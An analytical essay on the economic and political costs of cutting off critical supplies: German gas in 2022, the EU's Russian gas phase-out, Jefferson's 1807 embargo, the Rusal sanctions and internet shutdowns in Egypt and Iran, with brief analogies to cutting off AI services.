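A 20 per cent cut causes a 12 per cent loss if the elasticity is 0.02, but a 2.7 per cent loss if it is 0.05. That gap covers most of the difference between the competing forecasts. Nobody could have determined which value was right in March 2022 by asking plant managers. A manager whose glass furnace burns only gas will truthfully report that it cannot use another fuel, but the plant's customers can buy glass from abroad or switch to plastic. The economy as a whole is therefore more flexible than any of its factories, and it becomes more flexible with time. At least one glassmaker eventually converted its furnaces from gas to fuel oil.

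The last column helps explain why the imports mattered. With an elasticity of 0.05, losing 41 per cent of the gas would have cut German output by a quarter. The replacement gas kept the shortage small enough that a little flexibility was sufficient.

The cost share matters too, unless s is zero. If gas made up 2 per cent of costs instead of 1, a 20 per cent cut at an elasticity of 0.05 would reduce output by about 4.5 per cent. Oil has a share of about that size, which may be one reason the oil shocks of the 1970s did more damage. Nothing in the formula is specific to gas, so E could also stand for the supply of AI services.

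Prices offer a way to check such estimates afterwards. Moll and colleagues approximate the loss by multiplying the fall in gas imports, in logarithms, by the average of gas's share of the country's total spending before and after the shock. If imports fall by 30 per cent and the share rises from 1.2 to 4.8 per cent, the loss is 0.357 × 3 per cent, or about 1 per cent. The share actually rose from about 1 to about 4 per cent. Even if it had risen to a fifth, the loss would have stayed below 4 per cent. This check works only if prices can rise freely. If the government had held the price down and rationed gas, spending on gas would have stayed low however severe the shortage was.

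Hamilton agrees with most of this but objects that the formula assumes all workers and machines stay in use, when in a recession many do not. After past oil shocks, people who had to pay more for petrol bought fewer cars, and car factories stood idle. *What If?* left out this kind of effect. It calculated a loss of at most 2.3 per cent and rounded this up to 3 per cent to allow for what it had omitted. Hamilton accepts that such effects turned out to be small in Germany in 2022.

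Krebs doubts that this type of model is of any use in an energy crisis, and quotes a joke by the economist Larry Summers. In the joke, a country loses 80 per cent of its electricity, and some economists explain that output could not have fallen by more than 3 per cent because electricity is only 4 per cent of the economy. The criticism applies to economists who look only at the cost share, but not to the formula with a low elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.05, the formula implies that losing 80 per cent of an input with a cost share of 4 per cent would destroy about three quarters of output.

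### How much the crisis cost

Krebs also disputes that the outcome was mild. GDP hardly fell, but Krebs measures the cost of the crisis against what would have happened without it. The baseline is the research institutes' joint forecast from the spring of 2022, when they expected the economy to grow strongly after the pandemic. One year after the invasion, output was 4.3 per cent below that forecast. By the same method, the loss was 2.5 per cent in the first year of Covid-19 and 5.8 per cent in the financial crisis of 2008.

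These numbers understate the harm to workers. Wages rose more slowly than prices, and after a year they bought 3.4 per cent less than the institutes had forecast. The shortfall was 0.8 per cent in the pandemic and 0.4 per cent in the financial crisis. Unemployment barely changed, but real wages fell by 4 per cent in 2022, the largest drop since records began in 1950. One reason is that Germany's bill for imported energy almost doubled, from 70 to 137 billion euros. That money went abroad, and GDP does not show the loss because it measures only what a country produces.

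The forecast is a good baseline only if Germany would have grown as expected without the war. Krebs finds three other explanations for the disappointing growth unconvincing, because supply chains were recovering, trade with China was growing, and the rise in sick leave had begun before the invasion. Krebs adds that the spring forecast already took some of the higher energy prices into account, so the true loss may be larger. But forecasts of a rebound are often wrong, and this method counts every shortfall as a cost of the crisis, including the effects of uncertainty about the war and of the European Central Bank's higher interest rates, which a gas embargo would not necessarily have caused.

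Moll and colleagues mostly compare output with its level before the crisis. They say a 12 per cent loss would mean that Germany had been on course to grow by about 12 per cent, which is absurd. This rules out the highest forecasts as descriptions of what happened, but not Krebs's 4.3 per cent, because growth of 4 per cent after a pandemic is quite plausible. Krebs compares output with what it would have been without the crisis. That is the better baseline for judging what the crisis cost, because an economy that stands still has lost the growth it would have had.

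The two sides are still closer than they sound. Krebs's 4.3 per cent appears to be the gap at the end of the first year, whereas *What If?* gave a loss for the whole year. A gap that grows steadily from nothing to 4.3 per cent averages less than 3 per cent. Krebs also puts the cost of the crisis at 100 billion euros, again less than 3 per cent of a year's German output. That is within the range in *What If?*, near the top, although Krebs's figure covers more than the loss of gas.

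Krebs also disagrees with Moll and colleagues about whether substitution worked. He cites an analysis by the research institutes which found that industry achieved only a third of its gas savings by switching fuels or using gas more efficiently, and the rest by producing less. Moll and colleagues would count some of that lost production as substitution, because a country that makes less ammonia and imports more has replaced gas with foreign ammonia. Workers at the ammonia plant can lose a lot from this even if the economy as a whole loses little.

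### Whether Germany could have stopped buying in April

The events of autumn 2022 don't settle whether Germany could have withstood an embargo that spring, because it kept importing Russian gas and filling its storage between April and August. Many people believe this gas got the country through the winter.

Moll and colleagues tested this belief by subtracting the Russian gas that Germany took in from April to August from what it had in storage at the end of the winter. Those imports came to about 100 terawatt-hours, or 40 per cent of Germany's storage capacity. Storage ended the winter about 65 per cent full, so without the Russian gas it would have been about 25 per cent full. That is about 60 terawatt-hours, more than the 35 left in March 2018. Storage would not have run out in the summer either, because Germans use only about a third as much gas then as in winter.

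Moll and colleagues regard 25 per cent as a lower bound, because an earlier stop would have pushed people to save more and because storage was so full in the autumn that LNG tankers had to wait off the European coast. But they also assume that just as much gas would have come from elsewhere. If the whole of Europe had stopped buying Russian gas in April, Germany's neighbours would have competed harder for the same tankers. Krebs expects prices would have risen above 300 euros per megawatt-hour and stayed there until winter. Moll and colleagues accept that an earlier stop would probably have brought higher prices and higher economic costs. Germany might therefore have had enough gas and still had a worse recession.

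Krebs attributes the milder outcome partly to government decisions and partly to luck, above all a mild winter and weak demand for LNG in Asia. According to the research institutes, gas use fell by 17 per cent from 2021 to 2022, and warmer weather accounted for 6 percentage points, or about 35 per cent of the fall. Moll and colleagues find that weather explains less than 13 per cent of the savings. The estimates differ mainly because the institutes compare 2022 with 2021, the coldest year since 2013, while Moll and colleagues compare it with the long-term warming trend. Moll and colleagues also list bad luck, including the French reactor outages, the drought and a fire that closed a large American LNG plant for eight months.

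In April, the German government could not know how cold the coming months would be. By Moll and colleagues' own figures, a year as cold as 2021 would have required another 61 terawatt-hours of gas, and an April embargo would have left only 60 in storage. To keep that reserve in a cold year, people would have had to save an extra 6 per cent or so of a normal year's consumption. That was probably achievable, given how much they saved anyway, but it was a gamble. The embargo looks survivable in hindsight, and Scholz's government was wrong to expect a collapse, though it had some reason to be nervous.

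Waiting made an embargo cheaper for Germany, which used the time to fill its storage and find other suppliers. By the autumn it could have managed without Russian pipeline gas, but waiting had also made an embargo less useful, because gas was no longer flowing through Nord Stream 1.

### The European Union's phase-out

Europe as a whole kept buying some Russian gas, both by pipeline and as LNG. Russia's share of the European Union's pipeline imports fell from 40 per cent in 2021 to about 11 per cent in 2024, according to Council figures in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *EU approves plan to phase out Russian gas imports by 2028* (2025).

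In January 2026 the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/261* (2026) to end imports of Russian gas. Hungary and Slovakia opposed it, as Agence Europe reported in *European ministers approve regulation for definitive end to Russian gas imports*. Sanctions would have needed every member state's agreement, but the other governments could pass a regulation without these two.

The law gives importers a long wind-down period, meaning the time between ordering a cut-off and completing it. The European Parliament's summary, *Phasing out Russian natural gas imports and improving monitoring of potential energy dependencies* (2026), sets out the dates:

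| Type of contract | Ban applies from |
|---|---|
| Short-term, LNG | 25 April 2026 |
| Short-term, pipeline gas | 17 June 2026 |
| Long-term, LNG | 1 January 2027 |
| Long-term, pipeline gas | 30 September 2027, or 1 November 2027 at the latest |

The final step, a ban on long-term pipeline contracts, starts in September 2027 if member states are on track to fill their storage sites for the winter, and otherwise up to a month later. If a country declares an emergency and its supply is in serious danger, the European Commission can suspend the ban for up to four weeks. Governments had until March 2026 to produce plans for replacing Russian gas. These provisions address the fears of 2022 fairly directly, since they give buyers time to find other gas and allow a pause if a winter goes badly.

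Euronews reported in July 2026 that EU imports of Russian gas were rising again (*Russian gas imports rise despite EU phase-out*). By mid-November, according to Euronews' *EU's Russian LNG bill hits €8.7 billion as import ban looms* (2026), the EU had spent 8.7 billion euros that year on LNG from the Russian Arctic and was still the main customer of the Yamal project there. That is around 200 million euros a week, about the same as the figure Moll and colleagues gave for Russia's gas exports in 2023.

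Germany's state-owned energy company SEFE, France's TotalEnergies and Spain's Naturgy have long-term contracts for Yamal gas. Some European companies had hoped to resell their cargoes outside Europe once the ban began. In June 2026 the office of the EU's energy commissioner ruled this out in a letter described in MarineLink's *EU Commission clarifies all Russian LNG trade is banned* (2026). Companies may not trade Russian LNG from 2027, wherever the buyer is.

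Russia cannot avert the phase-out by changing its behaviour, so the phase-out is not a threat. Commission officials confirmed in October that it would go ahead however the war ends (EconoTimes, *EU Says Russian Gas Phase-Out Will Stand Regardless of Ukraine War*, 2026). The EU has therefore given up the chance to offer renewed gas purchases in exchange for peace. But it is removing the dependence that made Germany afraid to act in 2022, and companies can invest in replacements without worrying that a peace deal will bring back cheap Russian gas.

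## Two American sanctions withdrawn after they hurt the sender's side

Germany never imposed a gas embargo, so nobody learned how long German voters and companies would have tolerated one. The United States imposed two sanctions that hurt its own side. In 1807 it stopped its foreign trade to pressure Britain and France, and it repealed the embargo after fourteen months, although neither country had changed its policy. In 2018 it cut off Rusal, a Russian aluminium producer. It began to relax those sanctions after seventeen days and lifted them in January 2019, by which time Rusal's main owner had given up control of the company.

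### Jefferson closes the ports

Britain and France were at war in 1807, and each was trying to ruin the other's trade. Britain seized neutral ships that sailed for French-controlled ports without first stopping in Britain, and France seized the ones that did stop there. American merchants could lose their cargo whichever rule they followed. The Royal Navy also took sailors off American ships, claiming they were British deserters. In June the British warship Leopard fired on the American warship Chesapeake to get four such men back, killing three of the crew.

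President Thomas Jefferson could give in, go to war or stop trading, and the country had little money for a war. Callaway's *The Cost of Being In-between* traces his choice to the 1760s and 1770s, when American colonists boycotted British goods and Britain changed its tax policy. In December 1807 Congress banned American ships from sailing to foreign ports and foreign ships from loading cargo in the United States. The embargo would keep ships and sailors out of the Royal Navy's reach, and Jefferson hoped it would also hurt Britain enough to change its policy. According to FEE's *Albert Gallatin and Jefferson's Embargo* (2024), Treasury Secretary Albert Gallatin told Jefferson this hope was "entirely groundless".

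Exports of American goods fell by more than 80 per cent, from 48.7 million dollars in 1807 to 9.4 million in 1808. Imports fell by only about half, because Congress let ships already abroad bring home goods that merchants had paid for. Irwin (2005), in *The Welfare Cost of Autarky*, points out that these figures understate the change, since the official year 1808 began in October 1807, almost three months before the embargo.

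Irwin estimated the cost to Americans from prices. Cotton, flour, tobacco and rice piled up at home, and their prices fell by about 27 per cent in six months. Imported goods eventually became about a third more expensive. In 1807 Americans earned 90.8 million dollars from exports and shipping and spent 85.1 million on imports. At embargo prices, the same imports would have cost 113.2 million, and the same exports and shipping would have earned only 66.3 million, assuming shipping rates fell as much as export prices. Irwin reduced this gap of 46.9 million by 7.7 million for customs duties the government still collected, 1.5 million to correct for the trade imbalance, and 4.6 million because people adapted, for instance by making more of their own cloth and glass. That leaves a loss of 33.1 million dollars, or 4.9 per cent of a year's national product.

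The allowance for adapting is partly guesswork, but it doesn't change the result much. The loss would be 5.5 per cent if nobody had adapted at all and 4.2 per cent if people had adapted about twice as much. (Irwin's 2001 draft put the loss at 8 per cent, which the published version replaced.)

The loss was much smaller than the roughly 13 per cent of national product that exports and shipping had earned. Nearly half of American imports were sugar, coffee, tea, wine and similar goods, and people could consume less of these without workshops having to close. With German gas, the fear was that the loss would be larger than the trade itself, because losing a cheap input would stop whole factories.

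The loss was very uneven, though. Irwin cites an index of industrial production that fell by 17 per cent in 1808. The entire fall came from businesses that depended on trade, such as shipbuilding, flour milling and fish curing. In Philadelphia, makers of carpets, glass and soap expanded, and lawyers profited from the many lawsuits over ships.

The embargo also hurt the federal government, which had drawn about 96 per cent of its revenue from customs duties. Callaway reports that a budget surplus of 7 million dollars turned into a deficit of 2.5 million within a year, and in December 1808 Gallatin warned Congress that the revenue from trade would soon disappear. The longer the embargo lasted, the less able the country was to pay for a war if the embargo failed.

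### Smuggling, enforcement and repeal

Historians disagree about how well the embargo stopped trade. Callaway writes that enforcement failed and that open defiance became the norm. Irwin thinks there was little smuggling until the end of 1808, when everybody expected repeal. Frankel (1982), in *The 1807–1809 Embargo Against Great Britain*, also argues that the government enforced the embargo effectively.

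Prices support Irwin and Frankel. *War and Welfare* (O'Rourke 2006) quotes Frankel's comparison of cotton prices, which were 27.5 per cent higher in Liverpool than in Charleston in 1807 and 293 per cent higher in the last two months of the embargo. Shipping cotton across the Atlantic would have been so profitable that the gap would have closed if many people had managed it. Most of the cotton stayed in the United States, although smugglers carried goods over Lake Champlain into Canada and English ships reportedly loaded cotton and rice on the Spanish side of the St Marys River, on the Florida border.

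But Callaway is right about the defiance, and the government had to police its own citizens more and more harshly to contain it. It first made shipowners post a bond worth twice the value of the ship and its cargo, and soon made owners of fishing boats post four times the value of their boats. From April 1808 crews could load cargo only while a revenue officer watched. In July Gallatin told Jefferson that Congress must either give the president "the most arbitrary powers" or drop the embargo. In January 1809 Congress allowed officials to seize carts and goods they suspected the owner meant to export, and let the president use the army against riots. Irwin's 5 per cent figure does not measure any of this coercion.

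New England, which lived from shipping, talked of leaving the Union. Irwin gives the votes in the House of Representatives, first on imposing the embargo and then on an amendment that would have kept it:

| Region | To impose it, December 1807 | To keep it, February 1809 |
|---|---|---|
| New England | 19 for, 15 against | 1 for, 28 against |
| Mid-Atlantic | 27 for, 16 against | 10 for, 33 against |
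| South | 28 for, 12 against | 18 for, 18 against |
| West | 8 for, 2 against | 4 for, 3 against |
| Total | 82 for, 45 against | 33 for, 82 against |

The opposition party, the Federalists, had voted against the embargo from the start, but Jefferson's own party shifted. All 19 of its New England members voted for the embargo in 1807, and 13 of the 14 who voted in 1809 wanted to end it.

Southern planters grew most of the export crops and might have been expected to rebel too, but southern members split evenly. Irwin relays some possible reasons: the South had suspended its bankruptcy laws, its crops kept well in storage, and many southerners hated Britain. Resistance therefore depended on how much people lost, how long they could wait for their money, and what they thought of the cause.

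Congress replaced the embargo in March 1809 with a ban on trade with only Britain, France and their possessions. Alexander Hamilton had predicted most of this in 1794. He wrote that an embargo would disrupt prices and revenue, cause disorder at home, and perhaps drive the government to "a disgraceful retreat".

### How much it hurt Britain

Frankel argues that the embargo hurt Britain more than historians had assumed. In Britain, the relative price of goods it used to import from America rose more than the relative price of British manufactures did in America. The embargo also came at a bad time for Britain, which had a poor harvest in 1808 and could get hardly any grain from the Baltic because of Napoleon's blockade.

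A large price increase does a country little harm if it spends little on the affected goods. The embargo cut the United States off from nearly all of its foreign trade, whereas Britain lost one trading partner and kept control of the sea. O'Rourke estimated that all the blockades and embargoes between 1807 and 1814 together reduced annual welfare by an average of 5 to 6 per cent in the United States (measured much as in Irwin's calculation) and less than 2 per cent in Britain. The worst American year was probably 1814, when the Royal Navy blockaded the coast. These averages can't isolate the embargo's effect on Britain, but they show that the United States was more exposed to a loss of trade.

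Spencer Perceval, the British chancellor of the exchequer, nevertheless feared that the West Indies would run short of food, and in March 1808 he proposed a naval order that would encourage American captains to break their own country's law. Lord Castlereagh, the war secretary, objected because he thought the embargo was the best chance of destroying Jefferson's party. George Canning, the foreign secretary, also preferred to do nothing, since the embargo seemed to be working in Britain's favour. Perceval got his way, and from April British warships let neutral vessels sail to the West Indies even without proper papers.

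British ministers disagreed, but they all watched American politics as well as British prices, because Americans might end the embargo for them. In Britain, by contrast, many of those who suffered were textile workers who could not vote, while farmers got more for their grain and shipowners were rid of their American competitors.

Britain was hurt, but not enough to yield in the time Americans were prepared to give it. Irwin adds that a milder American measure in 1811, a ban on British imports, coincided with a downturn in Britain and apparently helped persuade it to lift some of its restrictions. A sanction that the sender can sustain may achieve more than a harsher one that it soon has to drop.

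### Rusal and the price of aluminium

On 6 April 2018 the US government imposed sanctions on seven Russian oligarchs and twelve of their companies. They included Oleg Deripaska, the holding company En+, and Rusal, which Deripaska controlled through En+. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Designates Russian Oligarchs, Officials, and Entities* (2018) lists reasons including the occupation of Crimea, the fighting in eastern Ukraine, the arming of the Syrian government and attempts to subvert Western democracies. The Treasury froze the US assets of these people and companies and banned Americans from doing business with them. Foreign companies, such as a French carmaker, could also face sanctions if they knowingly did significant business with anyone on the list.

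Rusal made about 7 per cent of the world's aluminium. The Treasury expected some disruption and issued two licences on the same day as the sanctions to limit it. According to a legal summary on JD Supra, investors had until 7 May to sell their shares, and customers had two months, until 5 June, to wind down their contracts and find other suppliers. But anyone who owed Rusal money had to pay it into a blocked account, a condition that earlier licences had not imposed. Rusal therefore had little reason to keep delivering metal, because it could not use the money.

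The price of aluminium rose sharply. The U.S. Treasury (2018) later told Congress that Rusal's subsidiaries in the United States, Ireland, Sweden, Jamaica and Guinea would have faced imminent closure without sanctions relief. Some of these subsidiaries supplied other companies. The Irish plant, for example, refined bauxite ore into alumina, the powder that smelters turn into aluminium. If it had closed, smelters that Rusal did not own would have had to find their alumina elsewhere.

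Engineering News' *US extends deadline for Rusal sanctions, aluminium prices dive* reported that European leaders had asked President Trump to ease the sanctions and that the president of France was about to visit the White House. On 23 April the Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, moved the deadline for customers from 5 June to 23 October, citing "the impact on our partners and allies". The price of aluminium fell sharply the same day. Cleary Trade Watch (2018) noted that Americans also no longer had to pay Rusal through blocked accounts.

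In September the Treasury also postponed the October deadline, to 12 November (*OFAC Extends Expiration Date of General Licenses Related to EN+ and RUSAL*, 2018). It kept extending the licences, and by January 2019 it had reissued them as 13I, 14D and 16D, which were due to expire on the 28th, according to En+ Group (2019). On 27 January it took Rusal and En+ off the sanctions list.

### Did the threat to Rusal work?

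Deripaska gave up a lot to have the sanctions on his companies lifted. His stake in En+ fell from about 70 per cent to 44.95 per cent, and he could vote no more than 35 per cent of the shares. He received no cash for the shares he lost. Some went to a Russian bank that held them as collateral, and he donated others to a charitable foundation. Eight of the twelve directors of En+ had to be independent of him, and half the board had to be American or British. The companies had to certify every month that they were keeping to the agreement, and the Treasury could put them back on the list if they broke it. Deripaska himself stayed under sanctions, and any future dividends would go into a blocked account.

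The Treasury told Congress that the sanctions had been meant to reduce Deripaska's ownership and end his control of the companies. They succeeded by that standard, but the Treasury had not announced this aim on 6 April, when it spoke of making oligarchs bear the consequences of Russia's conduct. DW's *US to soften Rusal sanctions if oligarch sells* (2018) reported the offer on 23 April, after the price had jumped. Officials may have wanted a change of ownership all along, or they may have settled on it once they saw what a full cut-off would do to allied economies. The settlement required nothing of the Russian government in Ukraine or Syria.

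The order of events suggests that Rusal took the threat seriously. Soon after the announcement, the company asked the Treasury to remove it from the list, and it kept negotiating for eight months even though the United States had shown that it did not want the plants to close. Rusal could have refused and relied on repeated extensions.

One explanation is that the extensions became short. The first added twenty weeks, but the one in September added only twenty days. A customer will hesitate to order next year's metal from a company that may be off limits in three weeks. The repeated deadlines therefore kept hurting Rusal while hurting American and European manufacturers much less than a closure would have. This resembles Schelling's series of small threats.

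The sanctions also gave Rusal's managers and other shareholders a reason to push aside its owner, Deripaska, because doing so could save the business. Gregory Barker, a former British minister, led the negotiations for the companies. GAZ, a vehicle maker that Deripaska also controlled, was still under sanctions when Rusal was released, as the insurer London P&I Club noted in *US Sanctions relating to Russia* (2019). But GAZ had been granted extensions as well, so comparing the two doesn't show whether Rusal was released because of its importance abroad or because of the deal it made.

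The United States probably could not have shut Rusal out of the world market for long, and after 23 April Rusal had good reason to think so. But the United States could credibly keep Rusal in doubt about its future, and this was enough to change who controlled the company.

### How a few losers can undo a sanction

Jefferson's embargo cost about a twentieth of national product and lasted fourteen months. The Treasury started to retreat from its aluminium sanctions after seventeen days, though aluminium is a tiny part of the American economy. The size of the total loss therefore does not explain how quickly each government retreated.

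In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a sanction costs a country 300 million dollars. If 60 million households share the loss equally, each loses 5 dollars, and none will hire a lobbyist. If three companies bear all of it, each loses 100 million dollars and would gladly spend a few million to get an exemption.

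The people who lost from the Rusal sanctions were easy to identify, and some had governments that could take their case to the White House. If the price of aluminium rises by 500 dollars a tonne, a can factory that buys 20,000 tonnes a year pays 10 million dollars more, and a smelter competing with Rusal that sells the same amount earns that much more. The smelter's gain equals the factory's loss, but it doesn't keep the factory open, and the smelter's owners are unlikely to campaign for sanctions as loudly as the factory's owners campaign against them.

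Relief was also easier to grant in 2018. The Treasury could issue a licence in a day and still say the sanctions were in force, whereas ending the embargo took an act of Congress and meant admitting that the president's policy had failed. Officials who can make exceptions are likely to do so long before they withdraw the sanction itself.

But exceptions can be hard to contain. During the embargo, Jefferson let the governors of states short of wheat license shipments of flour along the coast. By mid-July 1808 the governor of Massachusetts had licensed 50,000 barrels. Jefferson suspected that some of this flour would end up abroad and asked him to stop. The governor refused, and predicted riots within three weeks if the flour ran out. An exemption for customers also helps the target, because it lets Rusal sell aluminium to European factories.

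An AI company that fears a cut-off might be better protected by a few hospitals and ministries that can't do without its models than by millions of users who would each lose a little. Similarly dependent users in German industry gave warnings in 2022, and others inside the US military resisted the removal of Claude in 2026.

The Rusal settlement also suggests that a government can limit the damage by targeting the owner and keeping the plants running. In a dispute with the people who control an AI company, a government could demand that they give up their votes or board seats while customers keep their service. This approach would need other shareholders willing to take over, as Rusal had. It would achieve little if the harm came from the AI system itself, because the new owners would be running the same system.

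## Governments that shut down their own internet

Gas and aluminium each matter far more to some industries than to others. The internet is closer to AI in this respect, because almost every kind of business uses it for many different tasks. Governments also switch it off often. Access Now's *When repression meets resistance*, the latest yearly count by a coalition of digital rights groups, lists 313 deliberate shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 the year before. The count covers national and regional blackouts and blocks on single platforms. In 2016 only 28 countries had any, according to The Wire's *India, Asia-Pacific and the Surge of Internet Shutdowns in 2025*, and the newcomers in 2025 included Lithuania and the United States.

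### Egypt in 2011

Protests against Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, began on 25 January 2011, and the protesters organised partly online. Three days later the government made the country's internet providers drop their international connections. About 23 million Egyptians used the internet regularly, and no government had ever tried to disconnect so many people. Service returned after five days, and Mubarak resigned nine days after that.

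The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimated that Egypt lost 90 million dollars, or 18 million a day, by shutting down its internet (Associated Press' *Egypt internet clampdown cost $90 mln, OECD says* (2011)). The estimate covered only the revenue that phone and internet companies lost. It left out losses to online shops, tourism and call centres (CIPESA's *OECD estimates economic impact of shutting down internet and mobile phone services* (2011)).

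One provider, Noor, which the stock exchange used, stayed online for a while after the others had gone. Arnaudo, Alva and colleagues (2013), in *Political and Economic Implications of Authoritarian Control of the Internet*, reject the common assumption that the government was protecting the exchange, which it closed during the protests anyway. They argue that rulers cut what serves the public but keep whatever serves their own interests. They suggest that the regime may have needed Noor for its own foreign transactions, but this is speculation.

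### Iran in 2026

Iran shut down its internet twice in 2026. *Iran's Two-Wave Internet Blackout* (2026), an analysis by the Iranian-American advocacy group NIAC, describes how the shutdowns happened.

Protests broke out in Iran in late December 2025 after the currency collapsed, and they spread to more than 187 cities. At first the authorities disrupted the internet only around the protests. On the night of 8 January they cut off nearly the whole country while security forces put the protests down. The crackdown killed at least 7,007 people according to one human rights group, and 3,117 according to the government. Amnesty International said the blackout was meant to hide the killing. The government called it a security measure and pointed to cyberattacks and foreign pressure. It partly restored access on 28 January.

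The second blackout began on 28 February, within minutes of American and Israeli air strikes, and connectivity fell to about 2 per cent of its earlier level. The ceasefire came on 8 April, but the shutdown lasted until 26 May, according to *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026). More than half of the 88 days counted in *The Internet as a Tool of Wartime Governance in Iran* (Amjadi, 2026) came after the fighting had stopped, when the government had a less obvious need to protect military communications. A month after the restoration, users said connections had become even slower and they could hardly reach Instagram or TikTok (Habibinia, 2026, *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks*).

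Iran's government mainly cut the link to the rest of the world. It has spent years building a national network that lets domestic websites, banks and apps run without that link, although NIAC reports that the January blackout still disrupted banking, health care and commerce. Some approved users kept their international access. During the second blackout, the Supreme National Security Council approved a scheme called Internet Pro, which sold ordinary international access to lawyers, medical professionals, members of the Chamber of Commerce and managers in technology companies. Users had to register with a national ID and phone number. Leaked documents suggest there were seven levels of access, with state-aligned media at the top. The Nursing Organization declined to take part, and a black market in unrestricted SIM cards developed.

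Internet Pro kept some important businesses working, and it may also have quietened the people best able to complain. In the Rusal case, a few companies and governments with a lot to lose got the sanctions relaxed within weeks. Iranian businesses had more trouble finding someone to lobby. The first vice president said the government opposed tiered access, the communications ministry said the restrictions did not come from it, and the president's office said the president wanted the connection restored.

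Estimates of the daily loss differ by a factor of eight.

| Source of the estimate | Loss per day |
|---|---|
| An official of Iran's IT trade association | 10 to 15 million dollars |
| Iran's communications ministry | 5 trillion tomans, about 38 million dollars |
| The COST calculator of NetBlocks, a monitoring group | about 37 million dollars |
| Independent economists cited by NIAC | 70 to 80 million dollars |

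The lowest estimate comes from Iran Daily's *Shutdown shock*, and it already includes indirect losses. NIAC gives the ministry's figure as $35.7 million and describes it as direct losses alone, which seems to be a mistake. ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026) traces the official figure to a January statement by the communications minister, Sattar Hashemi, who put the damage to the core digital economy at 500 billion tomans a day and the total with side effects at 5 trillion. The $37.7 million DW reported in April looks like the same 5 trillion tomans at another exchange rate.

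The COST figure, which Fox News reported as 1.56 million dollars an hour, is close to the ministry's. The match offers only limited confirmation because ASL19 could not establish how the ministry had calculated its number.

At 37 million dollars a day, the second blackout cost about 3.3 billion dollars. If Iran produces around 400 billion dollars a year, that is 0.8 per cent of annual output. Even at 80 million a day, the cost would be less than 2 per cent, well below the 5 per cent that Jefferson's embargo cost the United States.

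Businesses that depended on the connection suffered much more. Online sales fell by 80 per cent at the worst point. Saffron exporters lost touch with their foreign buyers, and competitors abroad reportedly registered Iranian varieties under their own brands.

The government knew this would happen. According to SBS, it said in January that many online businesses could not survive more than three weeks without a connection. A month later it began a shutdown that lasted more than twelve weeks. *Why Iran can’t afford to shut down the internet forever*, written before these events, argued that the economic and political cost of each shutdown limits how far the regime can go. Iran did eventually reconnect, so there may well be such a limit, but it allowed a much longer shutdown than the government's warning implied.

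### How to put a price on a shutdown

The best-known method comes from West (2016), in *Internet shutdowns cost countries $2.4 billion last year*, a study for the Brookings Institution. It multiplies a country's output by the fraction of the year that the internet was off and by the digital economy's share of output. It then adds a multiplier for the effect on everyone else:

loss = GDP × (days/365) × digital share × (1 + 1.54)

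For example, when West wrote, the United States produced 18.4 trillion dollars a year, and the internet sector made up about 6 per cent of that, or about 21 billion dollars a week. Adding another 1.54 dollars for each dollar of the sector's output gives West's figure of 54 billion dollars for the cost of a week without internet.

The multiplier comes from an estimate that each internet job supports 1.54 jobs elsewhere. Using it this way assumes that all those workers stop producing anything as soon as the connection fails.

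NetBlocks' *Cost of Shutdown Tool* (COST) automates this calculation and a similar one. NetBlocks calls the results rough estimates. For members of the G20, a group of large economies, the tool raises the digital share by 10 per cent a year from the date of the original figures. After nine years, that assumption alone makes the estimate 2.4 times as large.

Deloitte's *The economic impact of disruptions to Internet connectivity* (2016), which Facebook paid for, estimates that a shutdown costs $23.6 million a day per 10 million people in highly connected countries, $6.6 million in moderately connected ones and $0.6 million in poorly connected ones. Deloitte based these estimates on research that measured how broadband use affects economic growth over years, so it warns that they may be too high for a very short shutdown. It expects long or repeated shutdowns to do much more damage than it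 estimated, because companies stop investing.

A third approach compares economies with and without shutdowns. But governments tend to cut the internet during unrest, which would have hurt the economy anyway. The Internet Society (2025) therefore first predicts shutdowns from conflicts, elections and previous shutdowns, and then measures how output varies with the predicted shutdowns. This isolates the effect of shutdowns only if elections and past shutdowns don't affect the economy in other ways, which is doubtful, since investors may also wait for the result of an election.

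The three methods give estimates that differ roughly a hundredfold. The Internet Society estimates that one day without internet would cost Italy about 5 million dollars. Deloitte gives 141 million for a highly connected country with a similar population. West's formula, with a digital share of 3.5 per cent and an Italian output of 2.4 trillion dollars, gives nearly 600 million.

The Internet Society's figure is probably much too low. Its formula multiplies the loss by the proportion of that year's shutdowns that were national or regional, rather than blocks on particular services. In its worked example for India, that proportion is 35 per cent, and the estimated cost of ten days of total shutdown is only 83 million dollars. But there is no obvious reason to reduce the estimate for a total shutdown by about two thirds because other shutdowns that year were milder.

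West's formula overstates the loss if customers buy a week later, if domestic services keep running, or if the protests would have closed the shops anyway. It understates the loss if companies go bankrupt or foreign buyers leave for good. It also has a weakness seen with German gas: an input's share of the economy is a poor measure of the damage from losing it if nothing can replace it. Saffron growers, for example, are not part of the digital economy, but they needed email to sell their crop.

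Top10VPN's *The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2025* uses the COST tool to estimate that shutdowns worldwide cost 19.7 billion dollars in 2025, up from 7.7 billion in 2024 but below the 24.6 billion of 2022. The estimate covers only 212 major shutdowns in 28 countries, and it excludes blocks on social media after a year, on the assumption that people have moved to other platforms by then. Russia accounts for 11.9 billion of the total, including an approximation of 3.7 billion for a measure that let only the first 16 kilobytes of many Western websites load. The global total is at best a rough guide to the scale, because estimates for a single day in Italy differ by a factor of a hundred depending on the method.

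### When the stakes outweigh the cost

All the estimates show that shutdowns cost money, but governments order more of them every year. A ruler can leave the network on and let protesters use it, or turn it off and damage the economy. Political scientists call this choice the dictator's digital dilemma.

A threat to accept a large loss is credible if the sender expects that carrying it out would prevent a larger harm. Suppose a ruler believes that leaving the internet on raises his chance of being overthrown by 5 percentage points, and that a shutdown would cost the country $3.3 billion. If he counted the whole loss as his own, he would order the shutdown if staying in power was worth more than $66 billion to him. If he counted only a tenth of it, the threshold would fall to $6.6 billion. The lowest estimates of Mubarak's personal fortune were around $1 billion, more than ten times the OECD's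 estimate of what the shutdown cost Egypt.

Governments seem to limit the cost of shutdowns when less is at stake. Several countries cut the internet during school exams to stop cheating. In 2025 these shutdowns were almost as common as those meant to control information, but they usually lasted only a few hours, and Top10VPN puts their total cost at just over 140 million dollars. Algeria apparently stopped its exam shutdowns. Jordan restricted only messaging apps near exam centres, for up to 90 minutes at a time.

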